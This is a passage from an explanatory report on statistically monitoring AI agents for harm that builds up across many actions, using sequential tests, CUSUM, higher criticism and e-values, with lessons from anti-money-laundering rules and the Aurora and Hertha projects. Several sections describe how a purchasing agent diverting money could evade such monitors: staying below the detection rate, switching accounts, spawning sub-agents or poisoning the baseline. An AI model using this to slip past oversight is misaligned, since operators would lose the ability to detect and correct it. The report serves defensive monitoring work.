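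Rerunning makes it necessary to decide which differences matter, which is difficult because AI models often word the same answer differently each time. In Xu's tests, comparing only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Looking for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, their first analysis mistook a difference in wording for a leak, although the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. After correcting the analysis, they found no leaks in 80 trials.

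An operator who cannot compare runs could enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all offers once the assistant has read the reasons. This rule is a safety property and protects the secret, but it also stops harmless runs, as Schneider warns such substitutes do. Pandey and colleagues suggest a less disruptive solution: build each offer from the list of free slots alone. The reasons then cannot influence the offer, but the assistant also cannot use them for legitimate purposes.

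Two runs are enough to detect the calendar leak if the assistant always behaves the same way in the same situation. Other leaks take more runs to detect. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run reveals a different share, a monitor has to combine k runs to detect that the whole secret has leaked.

### Equal treatment across runs

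Fairness between groups also depends on many runs. Suppose a hiring agent handles one applicant per run and must meet Stewart's 80% standard, which compares two groups' selection rates. A single run covers only one applicant, so it has no second group's rate to compare.

Stewart's three-stage process selected 24% of protected applicants, whereas a fair one might select 46%, the majority's rate. A single protected applicant's rejection is weak evidence of unfairness, because the unfair process rejects 76% of such applicants and the fair one rejects 54%. By Xu's bound, a reviewer who sees one protected applicant's result can tell the two processes apart with a balanced accuracy of at most 61%. To reach 61%, the reviewer would have to flag every rejection, including those of the 54% whom the fair process rejects. The evidence becomes useful only when a monitor combines it over many applicants.

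A fixed number of runs can prove the calendar leak, but not that a long-run rate is unfair. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service that promises an average response time of at most one second over all its runs. However slow it has been so far, enough fast responses could still bring the average down to one second. Later selections could raise a low selection rate in the same way. The company can get a definite answer by applying the rule to a fixed set of decisions, such as all those from one quarter, but if the set is small, a fair process may fail by chance.

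*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) notes that the simplest monitors cannot check such statistics, because they only move between a fixed set of states, like the one that tracks whether an agent has read a file. The monitor has to keep counts or estimates for each group. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that does this as decisions arrive. In effect, it treats many separate decisions as one long run. This works only if someone records which group each person belongs to.

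### Gradual influence on users

The hardest comparisons involve runs that never took place. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that developers should keep records that link each harm to the people and companies that contributed to it. They define a party's causal contribution as

Pr(harm given what happened) − Pr(harm given the same trajectory without that party's decisions).

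This approach suits a harm with an identifiable moment, such as a data leak. An investigator could replay the trajectory without a faulty tool and see whether the leak still occurs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not cover harm that builds up over weeks or months without any single event that a monitor could detect. For example, people may lose autonomy as they hand over more decisions and consider fewer options, or small biases may compound across a population. They argue that the right comparison for such harms is with what users would have believed and chosen without the system's continuing influence.

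Suppose people let an assistant pick their news, and over six months the average user goes from eight sources a week to five, even though every recommendation was accurate and relevant. The company cannot tell from the assistant's logs, however many users they cover, whether the assistant caused the change, because people might have narrowed their reading anyway. It could find out by withholding the assistant from a randomly chosen group. If that group went from eight sources to seven, the assistant would account for two of the three sources lost.

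Measuring the news assistant's influence over six months requires comparing people who use it with people who don't. An auditor can't rerun those months for one person, as they can rerun the scheduling assistant with a different hidden reason. The comparison gives an average effect and does not identify which users the assistant influenced. It can also understate the effect if people without the assistant get their news from friends who use it.

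Even a reliable estimate would not show whether the influence was harmful. Some users may have dropped three sources because the assistant helped them see that they were unreliable. Hu and colleagues propose tracking how far a system narrows people's choices across a whole population, and having technical and social scientists jointly set the level that calls for action. They have not tested this proposal. Their experiments are about predicting, from the early part of a trajectory, whether an agent will fail at its task.

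## Adding up weak evidence

A running total can enforce a budget because every purchase has a known price, but a monitor often has no such definite quantity to add up. Suppose a company suspects that some of its purchasing agents are diverting money through small orders. In this example, about 5% of harmless orders and 10% of harmful ones go to a supplier the company has never used before.

A single order to a new supplier is very weak evidence of harm. If the company blocked every such order, it would stop 10% of the harmful orders and 5% of the harmless ones. By Xu's bound, a reviewer who knew only whether a single order went to a new supplier could not score above 52.5%, barely better than chance. Over hundreds of orders, the difference between 5% and 10% becomes easy to detect.

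### The log-likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the observation if the agent is diverting money, divided by its probability if the agent is not:

- New supplier: 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2
- Familiar supplier: 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947

Suppose the orders are independent, so that the supplier on one order doesn't change the odds for the next. The probability of a whole series is then the product of the probabilities of its orders, and the ratio for the series is the product of the single ratios. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

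ln [Pr(x₁, …, xₙ if harmful) ÷ Pr(x₁, …, xₙ if harmless)] = ℓ(x₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ),

where ℓ(x) is the natural logarithm of the ratio for order x. Each new supplier adds 0.693 to the total and each familiar one subtracts 0.054. The monitor needs to store only one number, as it did for the budget.

If 10 of an agent's first 100 orders go to new suppliers, the total is about 2.07, so a harmful agent is 7.9 times as likely as a harmless one to produce this series. But if the base rate is one agent in 1,000 diverting money, a ratio of 7.9 raises the probability that this agent is doing so to only 0.8%. Reaching 90% takes a ratio of about 9,000.

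### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, the sequential probability ratio test. The company chooses α, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless agent, and β, the chance of missing a harmful one. After each order, the monitor compares the total L with two thresholds:

- If L ≥ ln((1 − β)/α), stop and raise an alarm.
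- If L ≤ ln(β/(1 − α)), stop and treat the agent as harmless.
- Otherwise, wait for the next order.

With α = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the upper threshold is ln 9,000 ≈ 9.105 and the lower one is ln 0.10001 ≈ −2.302.

Teng and Ertin (2015), in *Wald-Kernel*, give Wald's approximation for the average length of the test. It assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold when the test stops. For a harmful agent, the arithmetic is:

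1. Average evidence per order: 0.10 × 0.6931 + 0.90 × (−0.05407) ≈ 0.02065.
2. Average total at the end: 0.9 × 9.105 + 0.1 × (−2.302) ≈ 7.964, because 90% of tests end at the upper threshold and 10% at the lower.
3. Average number of orders: 7.964 ÷ 0.02065 ≈ 386.

The same method gives about 138 orders to clear a harmless agent. A test that fixed the number of orders in advance would need about 660 to achieve the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whether the stream is harmful or harmless.

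The total usually overshoots a threshold slightly. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's thresholds therefore don't quite guarantee the chosen error rates. In this example, the false-alarm chance could be as high as 0.00011. Raising the upper threshold from ln 9,000 to ln 10,000 guarantees a chance of at most 0.0001 but requires about five more orders.

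At $950 each, 386 orders come to $366,700, whereas a $100,000 budget would have stopped the agent after 105. A direct limit on the harm is better where one exists. A stronger warning sign also helps. If 20% of harmful orders went to new suppliers instead of 10%, the average would fall from 386 orders to 57.

### When an agent changes partway

Wald's test ends once the monitor has cleared the agent, so it can miss an agent that behaves well for months and then starts diverting money, perhaps because it has read a web page containing malicious instructions. Continuing to add to the total doesn't solve this. After 1,000 harmless orders the total would average −16.7, and the agent would have to place about 809 harmful orders just to bring it back to zero.

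The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954. His method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), never lets the total fall below zero:

S₀ = 0, and Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + ℓ(xᵢ)).

The monitor raises an alarm when Sᵢ reaches a threshold h. A long record of good behaviour does not offset later evidence against the agent. If the total is at zero when the agent changes, an approximation like Wald's gives an average delay of (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) ÷ 0.02065 orders. The average number of harmless orders before a false alarm is (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0167, where 0.0167 is the average amount by which a harmless order lowers the total.

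| Threshold h | Average delay after the change | Average harmless orders before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ln 100 ≈ 4.6 | 175 | 5,650 |
| ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 | 286 | 59,400 |
| ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 | 398 | 598,000 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 111 more orders. At the highest threshold, a million harmless orders would produce fewer than two false alarms on average. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) cites a classical result by Lorden and Moustakides that no method with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay. The result assumes that the monitor uses the true probabilities before and after the change.

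*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tested a different cumulative measure on a simulated agent that changed gradually. Over 200 steps, the agent's use of safe tools fell from 75% to 15%, while its use of borderline tools rose from 20% to 75%. It never used a forbidden tool, so the per-action check did not trigger in any of the six runs. The cumulative measure crossed its threshold an average of 126 steps after the change began. A script chose the tools, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how a real language model would drift.

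### Rare harm among many actions

Wald's test and CUSUM both need to know which actions belong together. Sometimes a company has a million actions, suspects that a few are harmful and has no idea which agents took them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this problem in general form. In their model, each of n actions has a suspicion score. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by μ. The monitor must decide between two hypotheses:

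- All the scores come from N(0, 1).
- A small fraction ε come from N(μ, 1) and the rest from N(0, 1).

In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of 1,000,000 scores are shifted by about 2.04. If the shifted scores represent harmful actions, their effect is easier to detect above 4.07 than above 2.04, even though they cluster around 2.04. About 500 harmful actions score above 2.04, but so do about 20,700 harmless ones. If all million scores were harmless, about 23 would exceed 4.07 by chance, give or take 5. With the harmful actions included, the expected number is about 44.

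Higher criticism searches for the most revealing cutoff. Donoho and Jin took the name from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level. An older colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. For each cutoff, let p be the share of harmless scores expected above it and F the share actually observed. The statistic is the largest standardised excess over a range of small values of p:

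HC = max √n (F − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)).

At the 4.07 cutoff, this is about 4.3. The few most extreme scores can make the maximum erratic, so Donoho and Jin recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/n.

They also worked out when detection is possible at all. Write the harmful fraction as ε = n⁻ˢ, with s between ½ and 1, and the shift as μ = √(2r ln n). A larger s means rarer harm, and a larger r means a stronger signal. As n grows, higher criticism succeeds whenever r exceeds the detection boundary:

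- s − ½, if s is at most ¾
- (1 − √(1 − s))², if s is above ¾

Below the boundary, every method fails, even one given the exact values of ε and μ. Higher criticism doesn't require either value. Identifying the harmful actions requires a stronger signal, with r above s. Between the two limits, a reviewer can establish that some actions are harmful but cannot reliably tell which. For 100 harmful actions in a million, detection becomes possible in theory at a shift of about 2.1 and identification at about 4.3.

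These limits describe what happens as n grows without end, and progress towards them can be very slow. In one case Donoho and Jin calculated, the signal was theoretically detectable but still below the approximate critical value with ten billion observations.

A reviewer in the middle region has to decide which actions to block. In the example with 1,000 harmful actions, checking the 44 highest-scoring actions at five minutes each would take less than four hours and find about 21 harmful ones. To find half of the harmful actions, the reviewer would have to check every action scoring above 2.04, which would take about 1,760 hours. Automatically blocking all of those actions would stop about 41 harmless ones for every harmful one.

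The alarm is more useful as a reason to slow down the whole batch, for instance by holding payments while investigators look for another sign of harm. They might also find a way to group the actions. Suppose every agent took 100 actions and ten agents took all 1,000 harmful ones. Adding each agent's scores and dividing by √100 would raise the shift for those ten agents from 2.04 to 20.4, making them unmistakable.

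Higher criticism also needs at least some scores to look unusual. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated campaigns to copy an AI model, each spread across 50 accounts that looked ordinary individually. Higher criticism detected at most 1% of the campaigns. A test for accounts whose requests shifted together did much better on some campaigns. Between 94% and 100% of the accounts it flagged were involved, but it found only 12% to 31% of each campaign's accounts.

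### Looking at the data repeatedly

Higher criticism tests one fixed batch. If a company ran it on 100 independent days of harmless traffic, with a 1% false-alarm chance each day, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. They fix the sample size in advance, so a monitor that checks after every action and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms more often than the test's stated rate.

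E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the agent is harmless. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as the winnings from betting against harmlessness in a game that is fair if the agent is harmless.

The likelihood ratio is an e-value. A bettor starts with $1, doubles it whenever an order goes to a new supplier and keeps 94.7% of it whenever an order goes to a familiar one. If the agent is harmless, the average multiplier is

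0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 1,

so the bettor cannot expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the bettor's wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. The monitor can check after every order, stop whenever it likes and raise an alarm at $10,000, and its false-alarm chance for that agent will still be at most 0.0001. This is Wald's test with the higher upper threshold and no lower one.

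The bettor's wealth shrinks while an agent behaves well, so detection takes longer if the agent changes later. Statisticians have extended e-values to detect such changes, using methods that *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) calls e-detectors.

### Dependent actions and unknown probabilities

Real agents' actions are rarely independent. An agent that furnishes a new office might place ten orders with the same new supplier. The monitor would count one piece of evidence ten times, adding 6.93 to the total, and a second such batch soon afterwards would set off a false alarm. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that dependence is normal for deployed language models, because earlier outputs, tools and users' reactions all affect what comes next.

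The betting test's guarantee holds even when orders are dependent, as long as a harmless agent's chance of using a new supplier, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 5%. The office orders break that condition, because once the first order goes to a new supplier, the second is very likely to go to the same one. The monitor could count each batch once, or calculate each order's likelihood ratio given the agent's history. Adding the logarithms of those ratios is still correct, but someone has to estimate the probabilities for every kind of history.

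Nobody is likely to know the harmful distribution exactly either. If a harmful agent used new suppliers for 7% of its orders instead of 10%, each order would lower the total by 0.0018 on average. Wald's test would clear about seven in eight such agents. CUSUM would catch them when chance produced enough new suppliers close together, which would take more than 3,000 orders on average.

The monitor can hedge against this uncertainty by splitting its starting dollar between bets on rates of 7%, 10% and 20%, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value. At worst, one bet then has to grow three times as much to raise the alarm. That takes about 53 extra orders if the true rate is 10%, and about 290 if it is 7%. Even a bet designed for 7% needs about 2,450 orders to reach $10,000 at that rate, because each order provides so little evidence.

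The harmless distribution can be just as uncertain. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that any single learned model of normal behaviour is almost certainly a little wrong, so a test against it should eventually raise an alarm even if behaviour is normal. It proposes testing against a set of acceptable models and raising an alarm only if the evidence rules out all of them.

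A set of models helps only if one of them matches actual normal behaviour. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried to detect a further change in conversations where the model's performance was already declining from the first turn. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, no configuration had a detection rate above 6.7%. With that decline removed, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught the change in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

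### Opponents who adapt

An agent, or a person directing one, may learn what the monitor looks for. Against the original test, an agent could keep new suppliers below about 7.2% of its orders, the rate above which its total rises on average, or switch to a new account whenever its total became high. The monitor would then miss more harm, but the guarantee on false alarms would still hold because it concerns only harmless agents.

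Imitating normal behaviour delays detection but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Khilar gives the average time a test needs as roughly ln(1/α) ÷ D, where D is the average evidence per observation, so halving D doubles the wait. The opponent escapes detection entirely only when D is zero, meaning the monitor can't distinguish harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour.

Opponents can also interfere with the data that define normal behaviour. Every method Khilar tested detected sharply less when a campaign grew slowly while the monitor was learning its baseline. Using only old data for the baseline avoids this, but ordinary use changes too, which can cause false alarms. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks, when the target was 1%.

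### Betting tests on AI agents

Researchers have started to use these tests on AI agents, mainly to predict whether an agent will fail at its task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that scores an agent's progress after each step. It uses past runs to estimate how likely each sequence of scores is when the agent fails and when it succeeds, and uses the ratio of the two as evidence of failure. Because this ratio is only an estimate, Ville's guarantee no longer strictly applies. A version that relied on the guarantee exceeded the intended false-alarm rate on two of three datasets. E-valuator instead sets its threshold from the highest ratios reached in a separate set of successful runs.

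On one set of questions, with false alarms capped at 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of the unsuccessful runs and wrongly flagged 31% of the successful ones. The raw scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful runs as future work.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses simple yes-or-no signs much like the new supplier, such as an agent repeating an earlier action and getting an error. The method learns which combinations of signs tend to precede failure, bets on them at each step and intervenes when its wealth reaches 1/α. With a small coding agent, it reduced the amount of text the model processed by 34%, but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that didn't need intervention. That rate may be acceptable when a false alarm means abandoning one coding attempt, but it would be far too high for a company that froze an agent's payments after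 each alarm.

A simpler method sometimes does as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a rule that raises an alarm as soon as one safety score falls below a fixed threshold. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, E-valuator caught the largest number of unsafe conversations, but the simple rule raised its alarms earlier. The safety model read the whole conversation before giving each score, so the simple rule also used evidence from earlier turns.

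The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. With a general-purpose safety model, every method caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On a different dataset, with a model trained specifically to detect harm as it appeared, they caught nearly all unsafe responses.

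## Whose actions to add together, and over what period: lessons from money laundering

Before a monitor can use running totals, betting tests or group scores, somebody must decide which actions to combine. That decision has three parts. The unit of aggregation is the person, account, agent or group whose actions the monitor adds up. The window is the period or number of actions over which it adds them. The quantity is what it adds, such as dollars, messages or evidence of harm.

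Each choice leaves a gap. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent allows each agent $100,000 of payments per calendar year. An agent could stay within that limit and still cost the company far more by passing orders to a second agent, by spending $100,000 in late December and the same again in early January, or by signing a lease with no payments due until the next year. US banks have dealt with gaps like these for decades.

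### The $10,000 cash rule

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A customer with $27,000 in cash could otherwise avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000, so the federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day.

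| Choice | What the bank adds up | What stays outside the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Transactions by or for one person, across all the bank's US branches | Deposits at other banks, or by helpers whom the bank cannot connect to that person |
| Window | One business day | Deposits on the following days |
| Quantity | Cash paid in, or cash taken out | $9,000 paid in and $9,000 taken out, since neither total passes $10,000 |

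A bank counts weekend deposits as if they had arrived on the next business day. Deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday therefore total $12,000 and require a report, while the same deposits on Monday and Tuesday do not. A customer who deposited exactly $10,000 on each of about 250 business days could put $2.5 million a year into one bank without a cash report, or $10 million by doing the same at four banks.

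### Structuring and the question of purpose

Arranging cash transactions to avoid these reports is a crime called structuring. Its legal definition doesn't fix whose transactions to add together or over what period. FinCEN (2025) and four other US regulators restated in October 2025 that it covers transactions of any amount, by one person or several acting together, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement.

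Deposits spread over several days can therefore be illegal even though the bank does not have to add them together for a cash report. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 at a time on different days to avoid a cash report. If the bank has reason to suspect that purpose, and the deposits total at least $5,000, it must file a suspicious activity report.

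The law depends on the customer's purpose because deposits alone cannot distinguish a criminal from an honest customer. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 in cash every evening produces the same records as someone splitting $45,000 of drug money into five deposits. *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for bank examiners warns against assuming that deposits of $9,900 on a Monday and again on Wednesday amount to structuring. The bank should first look into the customer's history and the nature of the transactions. Sometimes there is physical evidence, such as a stack of money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting. FinCEN confirmed in its 2025 guidance that amounts close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to report suspicious activity.

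Banks thus have a mechanical rule for adding up transactions, which is easy to apply but has limits that anyone can look up, and a broader duty that covers activity outside those limits but requires judgement. How much an operator of AI agents needs a broader duty of this kind depends on the requirement it is enforcing. If an agent exceeds a budget, the company loses the same amount whatever the agent's motive, so totalling the spending over a longer period is more useful than investigating its purpose. Motive matters more when the company decides what to do next, because a faulty stock list needs a different fix from an agent that evades its manager.

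### Moving the threshold

The general threshold is still $10,000, the amount the Treasury set in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

Banks and other businesses filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. In a June letter asking FinCEN to raise the filing threshold, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited GAO's finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (Loudermilk, 2026), a bill the committee has advanced, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer,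 according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). GAO also recommended simpler and clearer rules for adding up related transactions in one day (regreport.info, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024).

FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) temporarily lowers the reporting threshold along parts of the border with Mexico. Until March 1, 2027, certain money services businesses there, a category that includes cheque cashers and money transmitters, must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Like the company that lowers its purchase limit from $1,000 to $900, FinCEN expects some people to keep their transactions below the new threshold, and it encourages these businesses to report customers who seem to be evading it.

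### Velocity checks on payment cards

Card companies often have to approve or refuse a payment within seconds, so they cannot investigate its purpose first. One of their main tools is the velocity check, which counts recent transactions or adds up their value and raises an alarm when the result is unusually high. They run many of these checks at once, grouping transactions in different ways and over different periods.

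Suppose a thief tests 500 stolen card numbers by making a $1 purchase with each at the same online shop, using one laptop. A count per card shows only one small purchase on each card. A count per device shows 500 purchases from one laptop, and a count per merchant shows a sudden rush at the shop. If the thief then uses one working card to spend $80 at each of 30 shops, no shop sees anything odd, but the number of purchases on the card and their total reveal the fraud.

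The window needs the same treatment. Take limits of 5 purchases an hour, 20 a day and 100 in 30 days:

- Six purchases in ten minutes exceed the hourly limit.
- One purchase an hour, day and night, never exceeds the hourly limit but breaks the daily one at the 21st purchase.
- Four purchases a day exceed only the 30-day limit, and only on day 26.

A long window catches slow activity, but late. A count that restarts at a fixed time can also miss a burst of activity that spans the restart. If a daily limit of 20 purchases resets at midnight, a thief can make 20 just before midnight and 20 just after. A sliding window, which always covers the previous 24 hours, counts all 40 together, but the monitor has to store the time of each purchase.

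Adding checks increases false alarms. Three units and four windows make 12 checks, and if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless customers, together they could flag up to 12%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the company could allow each check a rate of about 0.08%, but it would have to set every limit higher and would miss more fraud.

### Units that are too small or too large

Splitting one actor's activity between several accounts hides evidence, and so does mixing it with other people's. The suspicion scores from the higher-criticism example show by how much. There, each harmful action's score was 2.04 higher on average than a harmless one's. If a monitor adds up m independent scores, of which k belong to harmful actions, and divides by √m to keep the random variation constant, the total shifts by

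2.04 × k ÷ √m.

For a harmful agent that takes 100 actions, the result depends heavily on the grouping:

| Grouping | Harmful actions in the unit (k) | All actions in the unit (m) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | 100 | 100 | 20.4 |
| Ten accounts with 10 actions each | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| One account shared with 9 harmless agents | 100 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| A hundred accounts with 1 action each | 1 | 1 | 2.04 |
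| One account shared with 99 harmless agents | 100 | 10,000 | 2.04 |

Dividing the agent's actions equally among n accounts weakens the evidence in each account by a factor of √n. Sharing one account with n − 1 equally active harmless agents weakens the evidence by the same factor. At n = 100, the monitor does no better than if it judged a single action. An alarm on a shared account also doesn't identify which agent is responsible.

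A monitor can track who paid whom across many accounts instead of adding all the payments into one sum. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, has tested this idea twice on simulated payments.

### Project Aurora

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers added two kinds of laundering to the simulation. In layering, money spreads from one account through several layers of others and comes back together at the end. In smurfing, launderers break cash into deposits below the reporting threshold before moving it on.

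The study compared three views of the same data: each institution alone, each country's institutions together, and all six countries together. It tested a set of fixed rules, like those many banks use, and four machine-learning models on each view. The best model on the wider views was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of payments between accounts as well as each account's own activity.

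| Monitoring | Launderers found | False positives, compared with fixed rules at each institution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | Over 50% | About 40% fewer |
| Machine learning on pooled data from all countries, with privacy protection | About 75% | About 80% fewer |

The project's best-known results, up to three times as much laundering found and up to 80% fewer false positives, compare the bottom row with the top one, so they combine the effects of machine learning and pooled data. With machine learning in both cases, pooling raised the share of laundering found by a factor of less than 1.5. It had a larger effect on false positives, reducing them by about two-thirds. For every 100 false positives that the fixed rules produced, machine learning produced about 60 at separate institutions and 20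 on the pooled data.

Pooling helped the graph neural network most, because that model could use the links between accounts. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gained relatively little.

The conditions were favourable because no planted scheme lasted longer than 14 days, no record had missing fields, and the launderers did not change their methods in response to the monitoring. The BIS Innovation Hub's page on *Project Aurora* describes a second phase aimed at real-world proofs of concept.

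### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, better isolates the value of a wider view because its main comparison uses the same type of machine-learning model throughout. The project simulated a year of retail payments in the United Kingdom, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. The simulated data included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved about 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions.

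Each bank could see everything about its own customers, including cash and card payments. The operator of the payment system could see transfers between all the banks, but only each transfer's time, amount and purpose, with pseudonyms for the sender and receiver. The researchers trained the models on seven of the ten types of scheme, using data from the first nine months, and tested them on data from the last three months. They withheld the labels for the other three types to test how well the models detected unfamiliar schemes. Every system flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

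| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The figures show the share of illicit accounts each system found. The wider view alone found fewer than the banks' narrower but richer view. Adding it to what the banks already knew helped them find 12% more illicit accounts, a gain of five percentage points. For unfamiliar schemes, the project reports a 26% improvement, or eight points. The systems flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so if a system found 49% of the illicit accounts, about 49% of the accounts it flagged were illicit.

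Most of the benefit came from schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks. Detection accuracy doubled for some of these. The payment system did much worse when a scheme involved few accounts or moved money partly in cash, which the system does not record. Banks also had to work out when to trust the operator's scores. Training their own models to do this from past cases worked significantly better than taking the higher of the bank's and the operator's scores.

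The models described so far were trained on labelled examples of laundering. The project also tried an unsupervised method, which flags unusual behaviour without using labelled examples. On the payment system's data, it found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for the model trained on examples, and between 92% and 95% of its alarms were false. It also did worse on unfamiliar schemes, finding 5% of the accounts involved, compared with 31%. Flagging accounts at random would have found 1%. Most unusual behaviour is harmless, and a method without labelled examples cannot separate it from laundering.

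Both projects tested detectors on laundering schemes that experts had designed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real banks. The BIS Innovation Hub cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds, and reports that up to 95% of some banks' alerts are false.

### Sub-agents, shared keys and several providers

A bank customer who wants a second identity has to get past a document check, but creating one for an AI agent may take one line of code. Many agents can start sub-agents, which each handle part of a task. If every agent in the company has its own $100,000 limit, a main agent and its four sub-agents can spend $500,000 in total.

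The phrase "by or on behalf of" in the cash rule suggests a remedy. The company can attribute each payment to the person or task the sub-agent is working for, so that all five agents' payments count toward one total. The software that starts a sub-agent has to pass on a label identifying that person or task, and the sub-agent must not be able to change it.

Shared credentials cause the opposite error. Several agents may use the same API key, a code that identifies a customer's software to an outside service. A monitor that adds up activity by key then mixes a harmful agent's actions with other agents' actions, which weakens the evidence, as in the table above. An agent with access to several keys can also divide its activity between them. Some organisations have both problems.

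Other totals require data from more than one company. A business might run its agents on models from two developers and pay suppliers through three banks. As in Hertha, each developer and bank would see a different part of the activity. A developer that hosts a model can read the agent's instructions and the text it writes, but can't see what agents on a rival's model are doing. A payment company can see purchases by all of the agents, but not their instructions. Even within one developer's traffic, it may be unclear which actions to add together. Anthropic, for example, could not reliably group its business customers' requests into sessions.

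One solution, which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, is to give identifiers to individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, and attach information that others could look up before dealing with that instance. A bank or website could then tell that two requests came from the same agent, and perhaps who had deployed it.

To enforce a budget, a monitor needs to link each session's identifier to the person or company responsible, because a user with 50 sessions would have 50 identifiers. Somebody also has to verify that link. Banks and similar businesses already do this for people. FinCEN's 2026 border order, for example, requires businesses to check a customer's identification and record its number before they complete a covered transaction. Where users can create new identities with little effort and nobody checks them, any limit per identity is easy to evade,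 so a monitor may have to group accounts by how similarly they behave.

Hertha's result for unsupervised detection also suggests that if a monitor simply looks for unusual groups of agents, most of its alarms could be for harmless groups. Operators probably have few confirmed cases to learn from, because aggregate harm by AI agents is a newer problem than money laundering. Hertha's banks could improve their models because investigators kept telling them which flagged accounts were illicit, and operators of agents would need to collect the same kind of feedback.

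### The privacy objection

A monitor that adds up a person's actions across accounts and companies has to combine records that would otherwise stay separate. Critics of the cash rule argue that such systems grow without anyone deciding to expand them. Anthony (2026), in testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that FinCEN raises its penalties with inflation but not its reporting thresholds, so the reports cover more ordinary transactions each year. Keeping the records in one place is also a risk. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found FinCEN had fallen short of several data-protection requirements for the reports it holds.

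The objection may be stronger for AI agents. People use them for medical questions, job searches and private messages as well as payments, so an identifier that linked all of a person's agents across companies could expose most of that person's life.

Aurora tested three techniques for protecting the data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Local differential privacy adds random noise to each record before an institution shares it. In federated learning, each institution trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model.

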